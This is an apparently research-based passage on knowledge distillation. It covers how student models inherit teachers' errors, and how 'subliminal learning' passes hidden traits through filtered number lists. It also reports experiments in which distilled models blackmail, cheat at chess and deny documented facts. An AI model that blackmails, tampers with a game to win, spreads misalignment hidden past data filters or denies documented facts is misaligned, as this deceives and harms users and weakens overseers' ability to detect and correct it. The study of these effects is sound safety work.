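A student may also reach the teacher's answers in a different way. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2023), Wu, Lubana and colleagues summarised earlier work as finding that students infrequently make the same errors as their teachers. For their own experiments, they made images with several clues to the right label, including a picture of an object, a picture of clothing and the position of a scrambled patch. Standard distillation led students to rely mainly on the simplest clue in their own training images. If those images contained different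 clues from the teacher's training images, a student could match the teacher's outputs while using another clue. It could then make mistakes on different images from the teacher when the clues no longer pointed to the same label.

These findings are compatible with the house-price calculation, which applies to a student that has fitted its targets perfectly. Students came close to doing so on the handwritten digits but not on the photographs. The kind of error probably matters too. A mistake that follows a simple rule, such as adding $10,000 to every price, is easy to learn because it appears in every example. But a mistake about one oddly lit photograph appears only once, so a student has little reason to repeat it on a different one. A low overall overlap in errors can therefore hide a few systematic mistakes that the student copied completely.

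### A mistake planted on purpose

Researchers can test whether a student learns a particular mistake by putting that mistake into the teacher. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for on-policy distillation and found that the result depended on how training measured the difference between teacher and student.

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are equal. It gives different values depending on which model's probabilities do the weighting. With q for the teacher's probability of a token and π for the student's,

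forward KL = Σ q log(q/π)

reverse KL = Σ π log(π/q)

Forward KL is large when the student rarely does something the teacher does often, while reverse KL is large when the student often does something the teacher rarely does. Matching the teacher's full list of probabilities, as in the Canberra and Sydney example, amounts to minimising forward KL. The common version of on-policy distillation minimises reverse KL.

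Both measures reach their minimum when the student equals the teacher, so with unlimited training a student flexible enough to match its teacher would pick up its errors under either of them. The speed differs, however. Suppose the models face a choice between an error and a correct continuation, and that the teacher errs with probability q and the student with probability p. In a simplified model with learning rate η, each visit to this choice moves the student's log-odds of erring, log(p/(1 − p)), by

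forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, forward KL moves the log-odds by about 0.4η and reverse KL by about 0.008η, a fiftieth as much. The reverse KL update is smaller because it is multiplied by p, the student's probability of making the error, so the more rarely a student makes an error, the less reverse KL pushes it towards making it more often.

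Li and colleagues gave models eight items and asked them to list each one with a score. They fine-tuned the teachers on lists, a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers then left out the last item in 19–22% of their lists. Before training, the students made this mistake in at most one of 808 lists. After 42 steps, training with forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families. Training with reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points.

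Ordinary fine-tuning on lists written by the teacher raised the error rate by 19 to 23 points, so these students made the mistake about as often as their teachers. This result is the most relevant to followers of a proprietary model, because they usually have only its text. Reverse KL's protection against rare errors is available mainly to developers who can read the teacher's probabilities.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the small push explained the difference. They enlarged reverse KL's push to the size of forward KL's at the single point where the list could end early, and left everything else unchanged. The student then learned the mistake in every run on both pairs of models. When they instead shrank forward KL's push at that point, transmission fell by about half on one pair and to zero on the other.

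The protection is fragile, for several reasons:

- It may only delay the error. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it at the teacher's rate under reverse KL.
- It fails if the student already makes the mistake occasionally. Qwen3 students that started with the error in just 0.11% of their lists reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps.
- A common correction can carry a rare error with it. Li and colleagues made a student that often ran past the end of the list. Reverse KL taught it to stop, and it began stopping one item early in about 9% of lists. A teacher without the planted mistake cured the overrun just as well and passed on no early stopping.

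Outside the laboratory, most students probably already make some of their teacher's mistakes before they are trained on its outputs. Models pretrained on much the same web pages are exposed to many of the same misconceptions, so a follower may already make a particular mistake of its teacher's once in a thousand answers. Training with reverse KL could then make that mistake common.

A developer might also fail to notice the mistake. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token. If a student stops early in a fifth of its sampled lists, continuing is still more likely than stopping, so greedy decoding produces a complete list. On Qwen3, students looked almost perfect in greedy tests even though they made the mistake as often as their teacher when sampled. Li and colleagues recommend sampling many answers from a distilled student before trusting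 it.

Their planted mistakes are simple, and each depends on one token. When they planted a wrong ID ten tokens long, students trained with forward KL learned to depart from the real ID but didn't learn the teacher's false one. The delay also may not apply to everything. In a mathematics run about 57 times longer, students trained with reverse KL began using teacher phrases they had never used before.

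### Geometry problems that never reach an answer

In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a flaw they had not planted in the teacher. They distilled a teacher with 8 billion weights, which reads both images and text, into a student with 2 billion. The teacher reached an answer on 99% of questions about charts, but it left 22% of its solutions to geometry problems unfinished because it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens.

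Yang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation, using reverse KL, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's written solutions. For SFT they normally kept only solutions with the right final answer. The two methods did about equally well on charts, but SFT was clearly better on geometry once the students had 900 training problems. To find out why, they also fine-tuned students on less strictly selected solutions.

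| Geometry model (900 training problems) | Solutions finished | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 65% | 36.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40.2% |
| SFT on all the teacher's solutions | 69% | about 44.5% |
| SFT on finished solutions, right or wrong | 74% | 47.3% |
| SFT on solutions with the right answer | 76% | 48.1% |
| Teacher | 78% | 57.0% |

Problems that only one of the two students finished accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point gap between on-policy distillation and SFT on correct solutions. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens didn't close the gap. Unfinished solutions fell from 120 to 50 out of 500 for the SFT students, but only from 186 to 168 for the on-policy students.

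These figures alone don't show inheritance, because the untrained student already left 35% of its solutions unfinished. On-policy distillation may have failed to fix a fault that both models already had, and hard problems could cause both to run on. Stronger evidence comes from a further run, in which Yang and colleagues took the SFT student that finished 76% of its solutions and continued training it with on-policy distillation from the same teacher. It then finished 62%. So on-policy training weakened an ability that the student had already acquired, although the run doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

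The teacher's behaviour on the student's work offers a likely explanation. Yang and colleagues had the teacher take over an on-policy student's solutions after 256 tokens. The teacher finished 34% of the solutions that the student had failed, compared with 90% of those that the student had gone on to finish. Throughout the failed solutions, the teacher's probability of stopping stayed below one in a thousand, so a student that learned to match the teacher there would also learn to keep writing.

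This would also explain why switching to forward KL didn't help, even though it greatly affected the planted error. Forward KL removes the factor that slows the learning of rare choices, but it still trains the student to match the teacher. If the teacher hardly ever stops on those pages, matching it more closely won't teach the student to stop there.

The comparison qualifies the usual argument for on-policy distillation, that students benefit from correction on their own mistakes. They benefit if the teacher can recover from those mistakes. A teacher that is reliable when writing its own solutions can be much less reliable when continuing another model's.

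### Copying the teacher too closely

In all of these cases the student copies something the teacher does. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether training can also push a student away from the truth as the student gets better at imitating its teacher. The paper calls this teacher hacking, after reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on an imperfect measure of quality while its actual quality gets worse.

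With ordinary models, nobody knows the true distribution of good answers or can measure how far a student is from it. The team therefore used one model, the oracle, as the true distribution. They distilled a teacher from the oracle and a student from the teacher, and could then compare the student with both.

Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. Generating fresh answers during training largely prevented it, as did using more varied prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues identify data diversity as the key factor.

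A laboratory that buys one file of Claude transcripts and trains on it many times is closer to the risky condition than one that can keep asking Claude new questions. Fresh answers stop the student from exploiting accidents of one particular set of answers, but they will still contain any mistake that the teacher makes in every set.

### What checking the answers removes

A developer with a list of known solutions can discard the teacher's wrong answers before training. For example, a training set might contain 500 answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and 500 answers giving advice about contracts, with 10% of each group wrong. Checking the mathematics removes 50 wrong answers. This lowers the share of wrong answers in the whole set from 10% to about 5%, but the share among the contract advice is still 10%. In the formula (1 − a)b, the correction a is 1 for the mathematics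 and 0 for the contract advice, so a single average for a doesn't show the difference between them.

A filter also discards wrong answers without correcting them, whereas the developer in the house-price calculation replaces the wrong price with the true one. If the teacher is wrong about every problem of a certain type, the filter removes them all. The student then doesn't inherit that mistake from those examples, but it also learns nothing about that type of problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the filter discarded 45% of the teacher's solutions to geometry problems and 20% of its solutions to chart problems.

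Their results also suggest that some of the benefit of an answer key may have little to do with correctness. Students trained on finished solutions, right or wrong, scored within 0.8 points of those trained only on correct ones. Given the uncertainty, correctness could still raise scores by up to about three points. The looser filter also supplied more examples, which may have made up for some of the wrong ones. Still, much of the key's benefit here came from removing solutions that never reached an answer, which a developer could do without an answer key.

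Most answer keys contain only the final answer. A teacher that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out will pass the check, and its student will learn from the faulty steps. Checking the steps too can work better, but it takes much more human effort.

Filtering is also harder to apply to on-policy distillation, which has no teacher answers to discard. Yang and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent, training only on student solutions that finished, but this didn't get the student to finish reliably again. Adding a task reward to the teacher's grades helps, but again only with questions that have an answer to check against.

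Developers often test the finished student with the same kind of answer key they used to filter the teacher's outputs. A distilled model can then do very well on mathematics tests, because the developer filtered out the teacher's mathematical errors, while its advice about contracts repeats the teacher's mistakes as often as it would have without the filtering, and no test counts them.

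## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model can acquire its teacher's trait from data that contains no visible sign of it, so a filter that looks for such signs can miss it. Nature published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026. The effect largely depends on the teacher and student having started as the same model.

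### From owls to numbers and back

The main experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers instruct a GPT-4.1 model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and it replies with more numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers take a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists. This is the student.
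5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. Training on number lists therefore doesn't produce the preference by itself.

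Cloud and colleagues also checked whether their filter had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to find the trait in the data, put examples of the data into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

The researchers got the same effect with teachers that wrote code instead of numbers, and with a misaligned teacher, meaning one that tended to give harmful answers. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the misaligned teacher's data. One student told a user who had had enough of her husband that *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, which Live Science used as the title of its article. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning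 looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers didn't. This version is closest to what followers do, since they often train on a teacher's reasoning and filter it for correctness.

Other traits can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at a chess game that a model could win only by tampering with it. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position, as well as the numbers it wrote. But text alone was enough to pass on some skill at counting letters, with one student improving from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

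A student may pick up the topic of its teacher's preference without picking up the preference itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told teachers to love or hate cats, then trained students on numbers the teachers produced. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students had mainly picked up the topic of cats. With the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference, so the result depends on the trait.

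### Why imitation can move a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀, and that a little training on the trait moves the teacher to θ_T. The student then takes one sufficiently small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, and reaches θ_S. The theorem says that this step can't move the student away from the teacher:

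(θ_S − θ₀) · (θ_T − θ₀) ≥ 0

The dot product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the inequality from the training step. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(θ_T − θ₀). If training minimises the squared difference with a learning rate η, the left side of the inequality is about η‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖². A squared length can't be negative, but it can be zero if the teacher's training on the trait didn't affect its outputs on those inputs.

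An imaginary model with two weights, a and b, shows how the trait can pass from teacher to student through numbers. Both weights start at zero. The model's score for owls is 2a + b, and the number it writes is a − b. Training on owls moves the teacher to a = 2 and b = 1, so it now writes 1 instead of 0. A student that also starts at zero and learns only to write 1 ends at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Its score for owls rises from 0 to 0.5, a tenth of the teacher's 5.

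Suppose a different developer's model has the same score for owls but writes b − a. Training it to write 1 moves it to a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which lowers its score for owls to −0.5. The same training data therefore has the opposite effect in a model with different internal connections.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the demonstration 100 times. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten. Nobody trains the spare outputs, but they change because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and learns only to match the three spare outputs on images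 of random noise. It then classifies 55% of real digits correctly, on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's ten digit outputs.

The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two directions throughout training: the one that moved the student toward the spare outputs and the one that would have improved its digit classification. The two were nearly at right angles on average, but they overlapped slightly in 78% of steps. When they removed this overlap from each update, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In this network, a very slight overlap sustained over many steps was enough to teach the student most of what it learned about digits.

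### Why a different starting model usually blocks the effect

The Nature paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model or "behaviourally matched" ones. A base model here is the model that training started from, which can be a finished assistant. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, which Cloud and colleagues think is because OpenAI probably trained both from the same saved version.

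*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests why language models behave this way. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. When the model writes about animals, this shift makes cats more likely. When it writes numbers, the shift changes the digits in ways specific to that model. A student that starts as the same model can reproduce those digits by learning the same shift, and it then favours cats as well. When the researchers removed the shift from a teacher but left the instruction in place, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

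In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the digits reflect ordinary associations. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines, for example, because people say that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If transfer depended on learned associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that the signal comes largely from accidental connections inside the network.

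The limit isn't absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number experiments with small research models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
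|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights but pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer therefore still occurs between different models, but it is usually much weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

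Traits passed between different models more easily through on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues used it to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. But in this method the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, including "bear", even when no animal appears in the text. In one pair of different-sized models, almost nothing passed once the researchers left animal names out of the comparison. Much of this transfer may therefore come from information that is visible in the probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass when the teacher only scores the student's text.

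### Which followers are exposed?

A laboratory that pretrains its own model and then trains it on Claude's text is largely protected from this kind of transfer. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so the laboratory can't start from them. If Claude has a tendency that leaves no readable trace in its answers, those answers are unlikely to pass it on to Kimi or DeepSeek's models, though they may pass on tendencies that do show. The same reasoning applies to the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, because they and R1 started from different weights.

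The risk is greater for a developer who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on answers from another version of the same model. For example, two public models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B share a starting point, so a hidden trait could pass from one to the other if the second were trained on the first's answers. It could also happen when a company trains a new version of its assistant from an old checkpoint, using the old assistant's answers. A smaller model with its own starting weights would be less exposed, even if the same company made it.

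It is uncertain how closely related two models must be for a trait to pass between them. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from each of two assistants in the OLMo 3 family helped predict the other's numbers, which suggests that separate assistant training doesn't always prevent transfer. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, however, models that shared only their weights from before pretraining passed on much less than identical ones.

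Whether a hidden trait transfers also depends on the training method. Developers who adapt a downloaded model often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible LoRA addition named a cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all retrained. So the developers most likely to start from a teacher's released weights are also likely to use the method that transfers hidden traits most easily.

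Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends entirely on LoRA. That now looks too strong, because Feng and colleagues got transfer with full retraining when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues also found it in a small model. But Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect is fragile still matters. One of their Qwen students mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same system prompt (standing instruction) as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13%, close to the original model's 9%. A follower whose system prompt changes after training might therefore show little of a trait it had acquired.

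### Traces that no single answer shows

Researchers have since shown that preferences planted in a teacher can pass to a student from a different model family, even after every explicit mention of them is filtered out. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked for what remained in the filtered answers using text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings.

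One test for a planted preference took the embedding of each answer and subtracted the average embedding of ordinary answers to the same prompt. It then averaged the differences over the dataset, found the 20 closest terms in a large vocabulary, and checked whether any related to the preference. When the ordinary answers came from the same teacher without the preference, a related term appeared for 97% of the datasets that had the preference, with false alarms in 7% of the other comparisons. This is a correlation of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation fell to 0.46 when the teacher was treated as unknown and the ordinary answers came from other models.

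The terms closest to the teachers' answers show how faint the traces are. With a simpler embedding, the answers of a GPT-4.1 teacher that preferred the United Kingdom were close to "telly" and "bloke". A Qwen teacher with the same preference gave answers close to "Enjoy" and "Celebrate".

These results suggest that traits transfer between families differently from how they transfer in the number experiments. The embedding software has no connection to the teacher's weights, so it can detect a topic only if the answers lean slightly towards that topic in meaning. A student from another family could learn from the same lean. Feng and colleagues also favour this explanation, but Jürß and Liò didn't test it by removing the lean to see whether the transfer stopped. Filters that judge one answer at a time can miss such a lean because it becomes clear only across many answers.

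The method identifies a topic but not an attitude towards it, so a dataset that praises a country and one that attacks it could look alike. Jürß and Liò's datasets also came entirely from teachers with a single planted preference, while a developer's training data might contain several weaker ones. A follower that buys Claude's answers has no version of Claude known to be free of the preference, so it would have to compare Claude's answers with other models' answers, which worked less well.

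## Do a teacher's dispositions pass to another developer's model?

Traits that don't show in the training text pass mainly between copies of the same model, but most dispositions do show. An assistant that flatters people will flatter some of them in the transcripts a follower trains on, and a follower from any model family can learn from that. Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that deleting the answers that show a trait often fails to keep it from passing on, and that having a different model answer the same prompts works much better.

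Researchers at Google DeepMind published the first set of results in June, using the company's Gemini models. Arthur Conmy, a research engineer on the same team, then tested the main ideas on models that anyone can download, with teacher and student from different companies. He did this work independently of any employer, but the two sets of results don't come from completely separate groups. Both were published as informal posts, not peer-reviewed papers.

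### Three habits of a fine-tuned Gemini

The Google DeepMind team concentrated on SFT because most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seemed to be in place by the end of it. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only SFT after pretraining. The two kinds of model scored similarly on tests of misaligned decisions, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

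The researchers then chose three traits that Gemini showed after SFT and other models did not. A second model scored each of them.

- Doubt about the date. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and the score is the share of 800 prompts on which it questions whether the year really is 2026.
- Blackmail. In a scenario that the researchers themselves call highly contrived, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, and the score is how often it takes it.
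- Negative emotion. A tester tells the model again and again that it is wrong, and the score is the average intensity of the distress in its replies, from 0 to 10.

### The same prompts with different teachers

Two finished models can differ in their base model, their fine-tuning prompts and the answers to those prompts. To separate the effects of these differences, the team randomly picked 10,000 of the fine-tuning prompts for Olmo 3, which showed none of the three traits. They trained four copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, each with a different set of answers. One copy learned from Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The other three learned from new answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1, respectively.

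All four students had the same base model and saw the same prompts, so any differences between them must come from the answers they were trained on. The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and blackmailed, while the student trained on Olmo's original answers did neither. Across the three named teachers, students tended to score higher on these two traits when their teachers did. Kimi and GLM come from different companies than the student, so this is evidence that a student's dispositions can depend on a teacher from another developer, although here those two teachers were Chinese and the student American.

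The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often. The researchers conclude that the process is more complicated than direct copying, and suggest that, on these prompts, some of a teacher's traits may pass to the student while others don't.

A model may also have a low blackmail rate because it never notices the opportunity. The researchers think this is probably why the finished Olmo model doesn't blackmail, since its reasoning almost never mentions the possibility. But this doesn't fully explain the result for the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers. That student noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others, but it also had the lowest blackmail rate among runs in which the model noticed it.

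Negative emotion was the only one of the three traits in this experiment that did not depend mainly on the teacher's answers. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own fine-tuning data to Olmo's prompts, and with those prompts the choice of teacher made little difference. The base model also mattered, because Olmo's base scored well below Gemini's after training on Olmo data.

### Replacing answers works where deleting them fails

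The team next tried to find which answers caused these traits, starting by mixing Gemini's answers with Olmo's at random. Doubt about the date rose roughly in proportion to the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail seemed to emerge with a smaller share, though the results were noisier. Neither trait appeared suddenly, as it might if it depended on one or two examples.

They then changed the answers to one kind of prompt at a time. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. On 540, at least one played a role, for instance by speaking as a character. The date prompts turned out to control doubt about the date, and the roleplay prompts controlled blackmail, both in the same pattern:

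| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | little or not at all |
| none, prompts deleted | Gemini's | yes, almost as before |
| none, prompts deleted | Olmo's | little or not at all |

Gemini's answers to 5–10% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait, and using Olmo's answers to those prompts instead was enough to prevent it, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

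A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a student's tendency to show a trait in some kind of situation is a weighted average of what it learned from examples of that kind and what it carries over from everything else:

p = (n·y + m·r) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of examples of that kind, y is how often they show the trait, r is how often the student would show it after learning from all the other data alone, and m is the weight of that other data, counted in examples. With invented values of n = 700, y = 50%, m = 100 and r = 40%, the student shows the trait 49% of the time. If the developer deletes the 700 examples, n becomes zero and the other data alone determines the student's rate, which is 40%. If another teacher answers the same prompts without the trait, y becomes zero and the student's rate drops to 5%, because the 700 examples far outweigh the other data.

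By the same formula, deletion should work when r is small. If nothing else in the teacher's answers hints at a trait, deleting the examples of it would remove the trait too. Deleting roleplay is different from deleting a wrong solution in mathematics, because it still leaves thousands of other answers by a teacher disposed to roleplay.

The researchers think that Gemini blackmails largely because it readily plays along with a scenario, and that a student picks up this readiness along with everything else. The evidence for roleplay is weaker than it looks in the table. The team guessed most of its categories, and almost every swap they tried affected blackmail more than expected from the number of answers changed. In one case, they used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, and blackmail went up. Those prompts were requests from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix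 that Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused, and a developer screening for blackmail would have no reason to delete a refusal.

Doubt about the date was better behaved. Apart from the date prompts, no swap affected it more than expected.

### Gemma's distress in a Qwen student

The main Google DeepMind result used a Gemini teacher and a Gemini student. Outsiders can't repeat it because Google doesn't release Gemini's base model. Conmy used open models instead. He had a teacher answer 20,000 prompts, sampled in the same proportions as Olmo's fine-tuning data, then used LoRA to train a student from another model family on the answers. For one trait, the answers cost about $3 and the training about $30. He published the code and the trained models.

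Conmy's teacher for negative emotion was Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that becomes unusually distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, Conmy had a judge model read all the data and removed the 1,011 of 20,000 examples that contained any negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on the 0–10 scale, more than a comparison student that learned from Llama 3.1 70B.

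A stricter filter hardly helped. Conmy ran the judge three times and removed all 1,988 examples that any run had flagged. The average fell from 0.68 to 0.63, well within the variation between training runs. Nearly all the newly removed examples were borderline cases that no run had scored above 2.

These numbers are small on a scale that runs to 10. They mostly reflect an increase in replies scoring 1 or 2, and the student showed much less distress than Gemma. Occasionally, a reply showed stronger distress. One student trained on filtered data for a single pass wrote, "My mind is going around the drain."

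This finding may be compatible with the Google DeepMind result, even though the teacher there had little effect on negative emotion. Conmy deliberately chose Gemma 3, one of the available teachers that showed the most distress. Its effect was still faint, so a calmer teacher's effect could be too small to detect. The students also differed, and the base model clearly mattered in Google DeepMind's test.

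### Blackmail reaches one student and not another

To test for blackmail, Conmy used a scenario from Anthropic's research in which the model reads a company's email, finds out about an affair and could use it as leverage. His version also gives the model an explicit goal of serving American interests, which conflicts with what the company is doing. Gemma 4 31B blackmails essentially every time.

After training on Gemma's answers, Qwen3.5-9B committed blackmail in at most 1% of 90 runs in each condition. A Llama model with 3 billion weights reached at most 3%, but that low rate means little because nearly half of its outputs in one version of the test broke down into gibberish.

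The transfer did work with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had already trained as an assistant. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 test runs (4.7%) before the distillation and in 116 of 450 (26%) afterwards. The rate after distillation ranged from 21% to 31% across three training runs. Almost all the increase came in the version with the conflicting goal.

It isn't clear why Nemotron picked up the behaviour when Qwen did not. Nemotron was already an assistant, so it might be better at the reasoning and tool use that the scenario demands. Conmy looked at the transcripts and found little support for this, because both students used the email tool erratically and both engaged with the story. The teacher blackmails nearly always, while Qwen almost never does and Nemotron does a quarter of the time, so no one could have predicted either student's rate from the teacher's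 alone.

Conmy then repeated the comparison between deleting and replacing on the 844 of 20,000 prompts that a model had flagged as roleplay. Deleting these prompts left the blackmail rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with ones from the assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B lowered it to 8.7%. That Qwen model itself blackmails in only 2% of runs, so replacing 4% of the answers removed most of the effect, but perhaps not all.

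All of these rates come from a fictional scenario written to make blackmail tempting. They are useful for comparing student models, but they don't estimate how often a distilled model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work.

### False denials about China

Conmy's most striking result is about political censorship. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, his teacher model, the assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B, refuses, repeats state media or denies documented facts. The questions come from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge*, which also tested three large Chinese models and found that simple prompt changes made their answers much more truthful. Such models therefore often have the knowledge, and censorship is a disposition to withhold or deny it.

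Conmy asked each model 90 questions and measured the share of documented facts it actively denied. Qwen denied about 44%, while the student, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. Qwen's own base model would have been a poor student for this test because it already showed a good deal of censorship.

A classifier used to remove anything sensitive about China from the training data flagged 4 of the 20,000 examples. The student trained on the rest denied about 35% of the facts, so it had learned most of its teacher's tendency to deny them from answers on other subjects.

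The rise from 1% to 35% may somewhat exaggerate the teacher's influence. A base model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may rarely deny anything because it rarely gives a clear answer. A better comparison is with a student that learned to answer from an honest teacher, and Conmy trained such a student. He wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000. The student trained with Qwen's answers to the new prompts denied 48% of the facts, about as many as Qwen, while the one trained with answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is honest on these subjects, denied about 5%.

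In the second case Qwen had still written about 97% of the student's training data. A follower's developer could therefore use a few hundred honest answers to remove most of the censorship learned from a teacher, and keep nearly everything else the follower learned, if the developer knows which subjects to cover. A developer outside China would think of Tiananmen, but would find it much harder to write prompts for a tendency that nobody has noticed.

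### Why do the filters fail?

The Google DeepMind researchers listed seven possible explanations, and the experiments count against several of them.

Pretraining alone doesn't determine whether a model will show blackmail or doubt about the date, because the same Gemini base showed these traits after fine-tuning on one set of answers but not after fine-tuning on another. The prompts alone don't cause the traits either. Olmo's prompts also produced them, so Gemini's weren't necessary, but Olmo's did so only when paired with certain answers, so they weren't sufficient.

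Gaps in the prompts remain a plausible explanation for the findings on negative emotion. If no training example shows how to react to a user who rejects every answer, the student may fall back on behavior learned in pretraining. That would fit both the weak effect of the teacher and the strong effect of the base model.

Subliminal learning is substantially weaker between different models, a result that *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) replicated. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began from different weights, and Conmy's teachers and students came from different companies, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the main cause in either case.

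However, a teacher's traits can still pass to a student built on a different starting model. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tested this by training a Gemma student on outputs from a Qwen teacher that had been instructed to take on a false identity, after removing every form of the name. For each of the five identities tested, the student came to rank the teacher's false identity first. When the Qwen teacher posed as GPT, the Gemma student ranked GPT first after 100,000 examples. Preferences for animals and plants passed more weakly, though they also grew with the amount of data. This is another reason to be cautious about the identity tests described earlier, since a model can apparently come to favour the name GPT without learning from a GPT model or seeing the name in its fine-tuning data.

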